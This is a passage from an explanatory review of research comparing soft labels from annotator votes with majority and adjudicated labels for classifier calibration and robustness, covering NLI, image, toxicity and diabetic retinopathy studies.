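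The researchers tested the argument on about 1,500 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, for which 100 people each judged whether one sentence follows from the other. An "oracle" that output the recorded vote shares had an ECE of 0.25, which means the winning answer received 75% of the votes on average. RoBERTa, a language model trained in the standard way, matched the majority on only 74% of the items, but its ECE was 0.14, so by the usual measure it was better calibrated than the vote shares themselves.

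Baan and colleagues propose checking each item separately. Their strictest measure is the total variation distance between the model's probabilities and the vote shares. They also compare the entropies of the two distributions and check whether the model ranks all the answers in the same order as the voters. RoBERTa's average distance was 0.26, so about a quarter of its probability would have to move to other answers to match the votes. To set a realistic target, they drew 20 of the 100 votes on each item and treated the vote shares in that sample as a prediction. These samples came much closer to the full distribution than RoBERTa did.

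The oracle exaggerates the conflict because it has access to the votes. A real model has only the text and can't always predict which answer will win, so its accuracy against the majority is lower and closer to its confidence. Confidence that is calibrated to the majority does give the chance that most of a panel will agree with the model, which a user could want to know. But that chance depends on the size of the panel, as does the confidence of majority-trained models, and it answers neither of the questions that users usually ask.

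### The same models under two references

*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) compared training targets using both majority labels and vote shares as references. The data were 3,113 ChaosNLI items with 100 judgements each. Kohli trained DeBERTa, a small language model, on 2,179 of them, tested it on 467 and used the rest to decide when to stop training. The results are averages over five random starts.

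To measure calibration error against vote shares, Kohli sorted the model's probabilities for each possible answer into bins. In each bin, the error is the gap between the average probability and the average share of people who gave that answer.

| Training target | Accuracy | ECE, majority labels | Calibration error, vote shares | KL divergence | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 76.9% | 0.036 | 0.090 | 0.226 | 0.487 |
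| Label smoothing, 5% | 76.5% | 0.047 | 0.077 | 0.199 | 0.489 |
| Label smoothing, 30% | 77.4% | 0.099 | 0.050 | 0.177 | 0.460 |
| Label smoothing, 50% | 77.5% | 0.201 | 0.068 | 0.201 | 0.446 |
| Soft label | 77.8% | 0.098 | 0.031 | 0.136 | 0.643 |

The model trained on majority labels has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.036 against majority labels, compared with 0.098 for the model trained on soft labels. Against vote shares, the soft-label model has the lower error, at 0.031 compared with 0.090. A developer who followed common practice and chose by ECE against majority labels would have rejected the model that best predicts how people vote. Accuracy wouldn't have helped them choose, because the 0.9-point difference between the models isn't statistically significant.

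Label smoothing requires no extra annotation, and it brought the model's probabilities closer to the vote shares. But the entropy correlation did not rise above 0.489 at any of the five smoothing strengths Kohli tried, which is essentially the same as for majority labels. This is to be expected, because smoothing softens every label equally.

The effect is visible when the test items are divided into thirds by how much people disagreed. With 30% smoothing, the KL divergence was 0.177 in every third. With soft labels, it was 0.121 on the clearest third and 0.167 on the most contested. Smoothing by 50% did better than soft labels on the most contested third, at 0.143, but its divergence on the clearest third was 0.265, more than twice that of soft labels.

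The soft-label model may have had an unfair advantage because it learned from the same 100 people who supplied the test votes. Kohli therefore retrained the models on votes from 80 people and tested them on votes from the other 20. The entropy correlation was 0.577 for soft labels, 0.425 for majority labels and at most 0.417 for smoothing. The gap was wider with a larger RoBERTa model, at 0.615 for soft labels and 0.353 for majority labels.

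These results are strong evidence that models trained on real votes learn where people disagree. They don't show whether soft labels improve calibration to the true answer, because ChaosNLI has no outcome labels. Its creators also selected items on which earlier annotators had nearly split, so the benefit would probably be smaller on ordinary data.

### How many experts each measure needs

Kohli also trained models on soft labels from random subsets of the 100 people. The next table gives the fraction of the improvement from replacing majority labels with 100-vote soft labels that was achieved with each smaller number of votes.

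| Votes per item | Improvement in KL divergence | Improvement in entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

KL divergence levels off at about 10 votes, while the entropy correlation needs between 20 and 50. According to Kohli, this is because KL depends mainly on the share of the most popular answer, which a few votes estimate fairly well, while entropy also depends on the smaller shares, which small samples often miss. If 80% of people would say yes to one case and 60% to another, three voters will all agree 52% of the time on the first and 28% of the time on the second. When they all agree, the soft label shows no disagreement.

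Adding a small count to each answer makes up for some of the missing votes. With ten votes per item, adding a third of a vote to each of the three answers closed 99% of the gap in KL but only 87% of the gap in entropy correlation. The thresholds come from one task with three possible answers, so they are a rough guide at best. A smaller test on conversations that people had rated safe or unsafe showed the same pattern: three votes gave 90% of the improvement in KL and 62% in entropy correlation. Kohli always used all 100 votes to decide when to stop training, so a developer with only a few votes for that purpose may do somewhat worse.

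Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, collected about six annotations for each image of a handwritten digit and trained models on either soft labels or the majority vote from those annotations. For one small image network, soft labels cut the KL divergence on images that people had disagreed about from 1.66 to 0.67. Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024), in *CROWD-CALIBRATOR*, had less success with posts that up to five people had labelled as hateful or not. Soft labels slightly improved the calibration measures, but the model stayed highly confident on many posts that the annotators had disagreed about. Soft labels from a panel of five can therefore improve a model's average match to the votes without enabling it to identify contested cases reliably.

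### What temperature scaling can repair

Collecting more votes on each case doesn't correct a network that is overconfident in general. The simplest remedy is temperature scaling, which divides all the model's raw scores by one number, the temperature *T*, before softmax turns them into probabilities. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling to sum to one. A 90–10 output becomes 75–25 with *T* = 2 and 98.8–1.2 with *T* = 0.5.

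The developer chooses the value of *T* that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled cases held out from training. Fitting one number takes a fraction of a second and rarely overfits. In a test by Guo and colleagues on photos from 100 categories, temperature scaling cut a large network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. Matrix scaling, a more flexible method, replaces the single number with a full grid of weights, more than 10,000 numbers for 100 categories. It overfitted the held-out cases and raised the network's ECE to 25.5%.

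Even a single parameter, the temperature *T*, can be fitted badly on a small sample. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that if the model makes no mistakes on the calibration cases, the loss keeps falling as *T* approaches zero, so the fit pushes the model's confidence in every answer towards 100%. A model that is right 98% of the time has a 36% chance of making no mistakes on 50 cases. Mattei and Loureiro suggest ruling out temperatures below 1 or adding some smoothing to the fit. Smoothing is better for a model trained on vote shares, because it may need a temperature below 1 to correct its underconfidence about the true answer.

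Temperature scaling leaves the order of the answers unchanged, so it can't raise accuracy. It also does little to help a model identify contested cases. In Kohli's test, it raised the majority-trained model's entropy correlation only from 0.487 to 0.491. Baan and colleagues found a similar limit with RoBERTa. A temperature of 2 cut RoBERTa's ECE against majority labels from 0.14 to 0.03, but reduced its average distance from the vote shares only from 0.26 to 0.22. The model was badly wrong on fewer items, but it also matched the votes almost exactly on fewer. This was close to a best case for the method because the researchers chose the temperature on the test items.

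Temperature scaling is still useful for comparing training targets, because it removes differences in general confidence. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses it this way to compare families of image models. When Kohli gave each model its own temperature, the best label-smoothed model reached an entropy correlation of 0.494, compared with 0.654 for soft labels. Lower confidence therefore doesn't fully explain why soft labels are better at finding contested items.

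### Recalibrating to the truth with outcome labels

Temperature scaling calibrates a model to whichever labels the calibration cases have. With majority labels, the model's confidence moves towards the chance of matching the majority, while with outcome labels it moves towards the chance of being correct. A developer can therefore train on thousands of cases with expert votes, then correct the model's confidence using a much smaller set of cases with known outcomes.

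The developer draws a random sample of the cases on which the model will be used and obtains an outcome label for each. The model then predicts the outcome of each case, and the developer fits a correction that converts the model's outputs into the observed rates of correct predictions. The developer tests the correction on a second set of outcomes that were not used to fit it.

Suppose a model outputs the example panel's vote shares with one imaginary vote added to each side, so that 3–2, 4–1 and 5–0 become 57%, 71% and 86%. Scaling with a temperature of 0.36 changes these to 69%, 93% and 99%. If the experts err independently, all three are within about a point of the true chances that the majority is right.

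If all five experts err together on a tenth of cases, the correct figures are then 70% for a 3–2 vote, 93% for 4–1 and 60% for 5–0. The model's confidence therefore has to fall as the vote share rises from 80% to 100%, and no temperature can make it do so. Two other common corrections that Guo and colleagues describe also fail. Platt scaling multiplies the raw score by one number and adds another, so it can't make confidence rise and then fall. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, so it would give 79% for both 4–1 and 5–0 votes.

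Histogram binning does work here. It replaces the confidence in each bin with the share of that bin's answers that were right, so a unanimous case would get a confidence of 60%. The model would still give the wrong answer on 40% of those cases, but a doctor would know to order more tests.

A few outcomes can reveal a large shared error. Among 30 unanimous cases, a developer would expect less than one wrong verdict if the experts err independently, about five with the misleading scans and about 12 in the extreme example. Measuring a bin's accuracy precisely takes more outcomes. If the true accuracy is 93%, estimating it to within five points takes about 100.

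The sample also has to be representative. Doctors usually order a biopsy because something worries them, so disease is more common among biopsied cases than among the rest, and the developer learns little from them about the scans that everyone called healthy. In dermatology, many cases never get a biopsy, so the true answer can remain uncertain.

### When the distribution of verdicts is the answer

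On some questions, no later evidence could prove a panel wrong. One ChaosNLI item describes an elderly woman crafting a design on a loom and asks whether it follows that she is sewing. Of 100 people, 35 said yes, 34 said the description rules that out and 31 said neither. They disagreed about how to read the words. Baan and colleagues argue that a model should predict the distribution of human judgements in such cases. By that standard, a model that gives each answer a probability of about a third is as accurate as it can be.

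Khurana and colleagues apply the same idea to hate speech, arguing that a model should abstain when its probabilities are far from the likely spread of human opinion. Their system estimates that spread separately and compares it with the model's output. It roughly matched existing abstention methods on hate speech and outperformed them on natural language inference.

Treating this kind of disagreement as error destroys information. Kohli applied the Dawid–Skene method, which assumes one true answer per case, to conversations that more than 100 people had each rated safe or unsafe. For 98% of the conversations, the method assigned a probability of over 99% to a single answer. It treated people who disagreed with the prevailing view as unreliable, and estimated that raters recognised a safe conversation only 50–61% of the time. If safety is partly a matter of judgement, such high confidence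 in one answer is unwarranted. Kohli acknowledges, however, that someone who believes each conversation has a true answer could see the method as working as intended.

Even on contested questions, the distribution of votes reflects the particular group of people who voted. Baan and colleagues warn that one population's votes aren't universally correct, that a single average can hide groups with different views, and that careless answers can look like real disagreement. A model calibrated to crowd workers' votes may be badly calibrated to lawyers' votes.

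When a question has a factual answer, though, the distribution of opinion cannot replace it. In the standard collection of handwritten digits, which Pavlovic and colleagues studied, the original label is the digit the writer meant. When new annotators labelled a subset of the images, their majority vote differed from the original label about 3% of the time. If nine people in ten see a 1 where the writer meant a 7, a model that gives 1 a probability of 90% has predicted the readers correctly, but a bank that relies on it to read a cheque will probably pay the wrong amount.

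In practice, the choice between calibrating to the vote shares and calibrating to the true answer depends on whether any evidence could show that a unanimous panel was wrong. If none could, as with the woman at the loom, the vote shares are the proper reference.

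## How each target holds up on shifted, corrupted or unfamiliar inputs

A model that predicts a panel's votes well on familiar cases may do worse when a hospital buys a new scanner. Researchers often claim that soft labels make models more robust to such changes. They use "robust" for four different abilities, and the evidence for soft labels is much better for some than for others:

- handling new cases of the same kind as the training cases
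- handling cases from another source, such as a different scanner or another type of text
- resisting small changes to the input that someone designed to cause an error
- learning the right answers despite errors in the training labels.

### The making of CIFAR-10H

The claim goes back to *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019), which also introduced the CIFAR-10H votes. The researchers started from the 10,000 test photos of CIFAR-10, which show six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. Each photo is only 32 by 32 pixels, which suited the study because people rarely disagree about sharp photos.

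The team recruited 2,571 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker sorted 200 photos, 20 from each category, by clicking one of ten labels arranged around the photo. Label positions varied between workers, so a habit of clicking in one place wouldn't favour one category. After every 20 photos, workers saw an obvious one as an attention check, and the researchers dropped the 14 workers who got fewer than 75% of these right. That left 511,400 votes, 47 to 63 per photo. About 30% of the photos accounted for most of the disagreement.

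### New photos and more distant ones

Only the test photos had votes, so Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of image network on those, 9,000 at a time, and tested them on the 50,000 official training photos. Each network learned from either the official single labels or the vote shares.

They also tested the networks on photos that differed more and more from the training set. The most similar set, CIFAR-10.1, contained 2,000 newly collected photos that match CIFAR-10's contents. The second set contained 210,000 shrunken ImageNet photos of the same ten categories. The most distant set, ImageNet-Far, used broader categories, so that a gazelle counted as a deer and a zebra as a horse.

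| Test photos | Accuracy, single label | Accuracy, soft label | Log loss, single label | Log loss, soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-Far | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Soft labels gave higher accuracy and lower loss for every network on every test set. The benefit in percentage points grew as the test sets became less like the training data, as the researchers stress. But soft labels removed a smaller share of the errors on ImageNet-Far (about 4%) than on CIFAR-10 (about 6%).

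The fall in loss is larger on the distant photos (ImageNet-Far), but lower confidence across the board could account for the whole improvement. The networks trained on single labels were right half the time, yet their loss was 2.9, worse than the 2.30 they would have scored by giving every category a probability of 10%. They must have been very confident in many wrong answers. If they had kept the same answers but given each one a probability of 49% and split the rest evenly, their loss would have been about 1.8, the same as with soft labels. The experiment had no label-smoothing or temperature-scaling control to test this explanation.

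Peterson and colleagues compared other soft targets in a second experiment, but tested them only on photos close to the training data. They took networks already trained on the 50,000 official photos and trained them further on the photos with votes. One alternative was mixup, a blending method. Another gave every photo in a category the same soft label, the average of the votes for that category, so all cats had the same small probability of being a dog, however clear or blurred the photo. The table gives the loss on CIFAR-10.1 for five of the eight networks.

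| Network | Single label | Mixup | Category average | Each photo's own votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| DenseNet | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| ResNeXt | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| PyramidNet | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Pre-activation ResNet | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

Training on each photo's own votes clearly worked best for predicting how people would vote on other CIFAR-10 photos. On the new photos, which were scored against the official labels, it beat training on category averages for three of these networks and lost for two, so ten averages, one per category, did about as well as 9,000 separate distributions. The paper reports no loss of accuracy from human labels in this experiment, but it doesn't report a gain either.

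### Deliberately altered photos

An attacker who knows a network's weights can calculate how the loss changes with each pixel. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by the same amount, usually too small for a person to notice, in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this in smaller steps and is much harder to resist.

Peterson and colleagues attacked the networks from their second experiment by changing each pixel's brightness by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. After the FGSM attack, average accuracy was 20.8% for networks trained further on single labels and 24.5% for those trained further on soft labels. Compared with single labels, soft labels raised accuracy for five of the eight networks, by as much as 12 points, made no difference for one and lowered it slightly for two. After the PGD attack, accuracy was 0% with single labels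 and 1% with soft labels.

The paper's claim of robustness therefore depends mostly on the loss after FGSM, which soft labels cut from 5.7 to 2.8 on average. But the loss can halve without the network becoming harder to fool. If a yes/no model's raw scores are divided by 2, as temperature scaling would do, FGSM produces exactly the same altered photo, because the directions of the slopes don't change. If that photo leaves the right answer's score 4 below the wrong one's in the original model, the gap is 2 in the softened model. The loss falls from ln(1 + e⁴) = 4.02 to ln(1 + e²) = 2.13, but both models give the same wrong answer.

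Collins and colleagues later ran the FGSM attack with better controls. They changed the labels on 900 training photos and left 6,100 others with their official labels. The 900 received hard labels, random labels, uniform labels that favour no category, or the CIFAR-10H vote shares.

| Labels on the 900 photos | Log loss against vote shares | Calibration error | Loss after FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
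| Hard | 2.03 | 0.277 | 15.5 ± 7.5 |
| Random | 1.77 | 0.226 | 13.5 ± 1.4 |
| Uniform | 1.60 | 0.203 | 10.2 ± 3.8 |
| Vote shares | 1.33 | 0.201 | 8.8 ± 1.8 |

The 95% confidence intervals in the last column are too wide to separate vote shares from uniform labels. When only one person had judged each photo, that person's stated probabilities gave a lower loss after the attack (12.6) than a plain vote did (19.2). The paper gives no accuracy after the attack, and the researchers dropped the PGD attack because their measurements were unstable. These results don't give a developer who expects attacks good reason to rely on soft labels as a defence.

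### Text and photos from another source

The broadest test outside the training domain is *Aggregating soft labels from crowd annotations improves uncertainty estimation under distribution shift* (Wright and Augenstein, 2025). It covers four tasks, each with a different gap between training and test data:

- Entailment, or whether one text follows from another. The training set had only 800 pairs, and the test pairs came from a different collection.
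- Parts of speech, with training on tweets and testing on *Wall Street Journal* articles.
- Toxic comments, where the comments were of the same kind but the judges changed. The training votes came from annotators selected partly by identity group, and the test labels from an unrestricted pool.
- Photos, with training on CIFAR-10H and testing on the ImageNet photos of the same categories.

The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on the three text tasks and a vision transformer, a type of image network, on the photos. They built soft labels from the same votes in seven ways: raw vote shares, softmax of the counts, and five methods, including Dawid–Skene, that account for the annotators' skill or the item's difficulty. An eighth method averages those seven. For example, if a 3–2 vote gives yes 60% as a raw share, 73% under softmax and 95% under a method that gives more weight to the three who said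 yes, the average of those three is 76%.

The table gives the log loss on the new data, averaged over ten random starts. The researchers first fitted a temperature for every model on part of each test set, to even out differences in the models' overall confidence. A developer could do this only if they had some labelled cases from the new source.

| Training target | Entailment | Parts of speech | Toxicity | Photos |
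|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.596 | 0.712 | 0.459 | 0.527 |
| Vote share | 0.637 | 0.708 | 0.613 | 0.488 |
| Softmax of votes | 0.601 | 1.665 | 0.448 | 0.520 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.602 | 0.730 | 0.472 | 0.522 |
| Average of all seven | 0.595 | 0.687 | 0.440 | 0.500 |

Raw vote shares clearly beat the majority label only on photos, the kind of data behind the original claim. They made almost no difference on parts of speech and did much worse on toxicity, where their results varied widely between random starts. Their mean loss was also higher on entailment, but there were so few training pairs that none of the differences there was statistically significant.

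The average of the seven methods was the only soft target with a lower mean loss than the majority label on all four tasks, though the gap on entailment was only 0.001. Its F1 stayed close to the majority label's on three tasks and was 2.5 points higher on entailment, where scores varied by eight to ten points between random starts. Averaging is therefore a reasonable precaution for a developer who can't tell beforehand which method suits the data, though it improves the probabilities only a little and seldom changes the answers.

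An earlier version of the study, *Multi-View Knowledge Distillation from Crowd Annotations for Out-of-Domain Generalization* (Wright and Augenstein, 2022), also compared crowd labels with experts' gold labels. On the two tasks with fewer than 1,000 training examples, soft labels from the crowd led to better results on the new data than gold labels did. On part-of-speech tagging, gold labels alone gave the best results, possibly because researchers had made them by correcting the output of a program trained on *Wall Street Journal* articles, which were also the source of the test data.

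The two versions also differ on which soft labels suit toxic comments. In the 2022 version, MACE, a method that tries to detect careless annotators, did much better than softmax. In the 2025 version it did worse, with an F1 of 64.0 compared with 68.3. Because the ranking reversed between two versions of one study, it is a poor basis for choosing a method. Both versions also used RoBERTa, which is tiny by current standards, so they don't show whether fine-tuning a large language model on conflicting labels helps it on unfamiliar text.

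### Three explanations and a control

Soft labels could help on new data in three ways. They could stop a network from overfitting to ambiguous cases. To give a blurred animal a 100% chance of being a cat, a large network may have to memorise details of that one photo that won't help it with others. Softening could also act as a regulariser, which generally restrains the network's confidence, whatever the votes were. Or the votes could contain real information, such as which cats look like dogs.

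An experiment by Pavlovic and colleagues gives some support to the overfitting explanation. They trained small networks from several random starts on handwritten digits. On digits that had divided the annotators, networks trained on majority labels disagreed with one another more than networks trained on soft labels did, as they would if they were fitting ambiguous cases arbitrarily. But the experiment doesn't show whether the soft labels had to reflect real votes, because any softening might have reduced the disagreement.

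Soft labels may help because the votes carry information about each case, or only because softer labels regularise the network. The best control is to shuffle the vote shares among cases with the same majority answer. This keeps the same mix of 3–2 and 5–0 labels, and the labels still show that cats resemble dogs more than trucks on average, but not which cats do. If the real vote shares lead to better results than the shuffled ones, the votes on individual cases must contain useful information. With more than two possible answers, a developer can also keep the leading answer's probability and divide the rest among the others at random, which removes the information about which categories resemble each other. Label smoothing is a simpler control, but it softens clear and contested cases equally.

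The uniform labels that Collins and colleagues tested come close to such a control. They produced the same calibration error as real votes and about 60% of the reduction in log loss, so much of the benefit seems to come from softening alone. This comparison probably overstates the effect of regularisation, though, because the uniform labels still contained information about which photos were difficult. The researchers had chosen most of the 900 photos because people disagreed about them, and kept hard labels for the rest of the photos.

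Other results suggest that soft labels help because the votes carry real information. Kohli found that label smoothing brought a language model's probabilities closer to the votes without helping it identify contested items, while soft labels did both. On the ImageNet photos, Wright and Augenstein found that vote shares kept their advantage over majority labels after temperature scaling, so a uniform drop in confidence can't be the whole reason. This is strong evidence when the goal is to predict votes on familiar data, but the question is still open for unfamiliar data because none of these studies ran the shuffled control on data from another source.

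### Corrected labels and softer labels

When several people relabel a case, they may also correct a mistake in the original label. Comparing the original labels with the new vote shares therefore mixes the benefit of fixing errors with the benefit of recording disagreement. Pavlovic and colleagues point out that the 2019 study didn't separate the two. The problem is probably small for CIFAR-10H, where Wright and Augenstein report that the most common vote matches the official label on 99.2% of photos, but it can be large in other datasets.

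Pavlovic and colleagues had 480 people judge images from MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and Ambiguous-MNIST, in which a generative model had blended pairs of digits and a classifier had supplied the labels. For each image, annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. One version of the soft label counted an "unsure" as half a "yes". The majority label from these answers differed from the original label on about 3% of the MNIST images and 33% of the ambiguous ones.

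The researchers trained three small networks on the original labels, the new majority labels and the soft labels, and scored them all against the new majority labels. The table shows the change in accuracy at each step, in percentage points, as a range across the three networks.

| Test images | From original to new majority labels | From new majority to soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, unanimous | −0.9 to +0.6 | +1.2 to +1.9 |
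| MNIST, contested | −0.4 to +1.7 | +0.9 to +4.9 |
| Ambiguous, unanimous | +9.0 to +14.8 | +4.0 to +7.1 |
| Ambiguous, contested | +0.7 to +4.4 | +4.4 to +6.3 |

Correcting the labels helped most where people agreed and the classifier had been wrong. Soft labels brought a further gain in every row, although many of the MNIST gains were small compared with the variation between random starts. They improved the predicted probabilities more clearly. For one network on MNIST, the correlation between its confidence and the share of annotators who were unsure was −0.70 with soft labels and −0.47 with majority labels.

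The ambiguous digits also show the risk of taking labels from a model instead of people. One network trained on the classifier's labels agreed with those labels on 88% of the contested images but with the human majority on only 56%. Evaluating it on the original labels would have hidden the problem. All these tests used digits from the same collections as the training data, so they provide no evidence about digits from other sources.

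### When the majority label is the safer target

The soft-label results on photos depend on fairly careful votes. The CIFAR-10H workers had passed attention checks and chose the correct label about 95% of the time. When annotators are careless, their mistakes change the vote shares and look like doubt about the case.

Suppose two of five annotators always click "no tumour" without looking, and the other three are each right 90% of the time. A scan with a tumour gets 54% yes votes on average, and a healthy scan gets 6%. The majority vote is yes only if all three attentive annotators vote yes, which happens on 73% of tumours and 0.1% of healthy scans. When tumours and healthy scans look alike, the model's answer depends on how common tumours are among those scans. A model trained on soft labels answers yes only if at least about 92% of them show a tumour, compared with about 69% for a model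 trained on majority labels. Both thresholds are well above 50%, which would give the most right answers, but majority labels reduce the careless annotators' effect more. Identifying those two annotators and dropping their votes would be better still.

Estimating each annotator's reliability is the usual way to find careless annotators, but it can fail when people disagree for other reasons. On the toxic comments, Wright and Augenstein got an F1 of 68.3 by training on the majority label. MACE's soft labels gave 64.0, and those of GLAD, which estimates annotators' skill and each item's difficulty, gave 60.6. The researchers blame the skill estimates, since people can disagree about toxicity without being careless. That can't be the whole explanation, because Dawid–Skene also estimates each annotator's errors and scored highest, at 71.1.

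Softmax did the most harm on part-of-speech tagging, where its log loss was more than double that of the majority label, although F1 was unchanged. Similarly, in the theory of Cheng, Asi and Duchi, a wrong noise model can cancel the benefit of keeping every vote. A developer who knows little about why the annotators disagree should therefore also train a majority-label model, and prefer the soft labels only if they do better on trusted labels from the new source.

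## Medical image panels: majority, adjudicated and soft labels compared

Doctors who label medical images can discuss the cases they disagree on, which crowd workers rarely get to do. The answer they settle on is an adjudicated label. Like a majority label, it is a single answer, but one persuasive dissenter can overturn the majority during the discussion. Researchers have tried majority, adjudicated and soft labels with specialists, mostly in separate studies.

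### Labelling practice

*A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) examined the evidence for 36 approved AI products that analyse images of the eye. Published studies had tested the accuracy of these products on 167 datasets. Of these datasets, 17% had labels from one grader, 26% from two, and 25% from three or more. The studies didn't give the number of graders for the remaining third. They used these labels to test the products, so the figures don't show how developers label their training data.

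Graders who disagreed took a vote, talked until they agreed, or passed the image to a senior doctor. In some studies with a single grader, a second person checked only the images where the grader and the product disagreed. This method makes a product look more accurate than it is. Suppose the grader and the product are each wrong on 10% of images, including 5% where both are wrong. Even if the second person is always right, they correct the grader only where the grader and the product differ, and nobody rechecks the 5% where both are wrong. The product then appears to be right on 95% of images instead of 90%.

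### Retina specialists before and after discussion

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Doctors grade it from photographs as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. An early sign is the microaneurysm, which looks like a small red dot and is a bulge in a tiny blood vessel.

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, asked three retina specialists to grade a set of photographs independently. The specialists then discussed every photograph they had disagreed on until they reached a consensus. Three general ophthalmologists also graded the set but did not join the discussions. The table shows how well each group's grades identified moderate or worse disease on the 1,813 usable photographs, judged against the specialists' consensus.

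| Grades | Diseased eyes caught | Other eyes correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Each retina specialist | 74.4%, 74.6% and 82.1% | 99.1% to 99.3% |
| Majority of retina specialists | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| Each ophthalmologist | 74.9%, 75.2% and 76.4% | 97.5% to 99.1% |
| Majority of ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 98.1% |

Voting helped both groups, but the specialists' majority still missed 25 of the 210 photographs the consensus graded moderate or worse. On 22 of those, the majority had found no retinopathy. Across all five grades, discussion changed the majority's answer on 113 photographs, raising the grade on 97 and lowering it on 16. Mild disease was the hardest to see. Of the 125 eyes the consensus graded mild, the majority had called 58 healthy.

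The specialists probably look more accurate in this table than they were, because they helped set the reference labels they were scored against. They discussed only the photographs they disagreed on, so if all three missed the same lesion, the eye was labelled healthy and all three were scored as correct. If their errors were independent, this would happen on only about 1% of the diseased eyes, but it would happen more often if they tend to miss the same faint lesions.

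A retina specialist reviewed the 193 photographs on which the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the consensus. The most common cause of disagreement was a missed microaneurysm (36%), followed by confusion between a real lesion and an artefact such as a dust spot on the lens (20%). In 33 of the 39 artefact cases, the majority's grade was too severe. According to Krause and colleagues, the same artefacts recur across many images. A model trained on the majority's grades could therefore learn to treat these artefacts as signs of disease.

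### Adjudicated grades for tuning and testing

The same team trained a retinopathy-grading model on about 1.6 million photographs with ordinary grades from screening centres and ophthalmologists. They used a further 3,737 photographs with adjudicated grades to choose settings such as the image resolution and the learning rate, but not to train the model's weights.

The next table compares an earlier model with two later versions at detecting moderate or worse disease. The measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen diseased eye higher than a randomly chosen eye without the disease.

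| Answer key | Earlier model | Same model, higher resolution | Full new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of specialists | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Adjudicated consensus | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

The experiment by Krause and colleagues can't show how much of their model's improvement came from the small adjudicated set, although they credit the set with a substantial gain. The full model also had far more training images, a newer network design and a resolution of 779 by 779 pixels instead of 299 by 299, and it combined the predictions of ten networks. The researchers never tuned the same model on majority grades for comparison. They list training on adjudicated grades as future work.

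The study provides better evidence for using adjudicated labels in testing. For detecting mild or worse disease, higher image resolution seemed to help only slightly when the researchers scored the model against the majority's grades, but it raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 when they scored it against the consensus. A microaneurysm may fill one pixel or less at the lower resolution and about seven at the higher one, so the model can find lesions in the sharper image that it couldn't detect before. But the majority had graded nearly half of the mildly diseased eyes as healthy, so a model scored against those grades is penalized for finding disease in those eyes. A developer who relied on the majority's grades could have rejected a real improvement.

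The final model detected 97.1% of the eyes with moderate or worse disease, more than the specialists' majority vote did. It also wrongly flagged 7.7% of the other eyes, compared with 0.6% for the majority vote. The researchers set the model's thresholds low to suit screening, so the higher detection rate alone doesn't show that the model was more accurate. On the full five-grade scale, it agreed with the consensus about as well as an individual doctor did.

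### One output for each doctor

*Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a model for the same disease benefits from knowing which doctor gave which grade. The training set had 126,522 photographs. Fifty-four doctors had graded the training and validation photographs, but most had seen only a small fraction of them. Two doctors who graded the same photograph agreed only 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who graded a photograph twice gave the same grade 70.7% of the time.

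The baseline network learned from soft labels. A second network had a separate output for each of the 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 images, and one more for the remaining doctors. For a new photograph, it averaged the predictions from all 31 outputs.

A third version gave some doctors more weight than others. The researchers froze the 31 outputs and learned one weight for each. For every training photograph, they combined the predictions for the doctors who had not graded it and compared the result with the grades from the doctors who had. An output gained weight if it helped to predict other doctors' grades. This favours reliable doctors and those whose errors differ from other doctors' errors, because different errors partly cancel in an average.

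The test set had 3,547 photographs with adjudicated grades from three retina specialists. The researchers removed these specialists' grades from the training data. The table gives the error rates, averaged over ten runs, on the five grades and on the yes/no question of whether the disease is moderate or worse.

| Training method | Error, five grades | Error, yes/no |
|---|---|---|
| Soft label | 23.83% | 9.92% |
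| Labels adjusted for each doctor's estimated reliability | 23.74% | 10.12% |
| One output per doctor, equal weights | 21.86% | 9.75% |
| One output per doctor, learned weights | 20.58% | 9.07% |
| The same, with weights that vary by image | 20.63% | 9.12% |

A network with a separate output for each doctor, combined using learned weights, graded about 115 more test photographs correctly than one trained on soft labels. About 60% of that gain came from modelling the doctors separately, and the rest from weighting them. Estimating the doctors' reliability first, then training on a single set of adjusted labels, hardly helped. Separate outputs may have done better because only a few of the doctors had graded each photograph, and the network could estimate the missing grades.

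Guan and colleagues did not train a network on majority labels, so their experiment doesn't show whether soft labels work better. The learned weights also depend on how much each doctor agrees with the others, so doctors who share a mistake may get more weight.

In the same experiment, simplifying the labels before training led to more errors. Networks trained only on whether each eye had moderate or worse disease misclassified 11.27% of photographs on that question, compared with 9.92% for networks trained on all five grades. The finer grades evidently provided useful information for training, even when the network only had to make the two-way distinction.

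### Soft labels from pathologists

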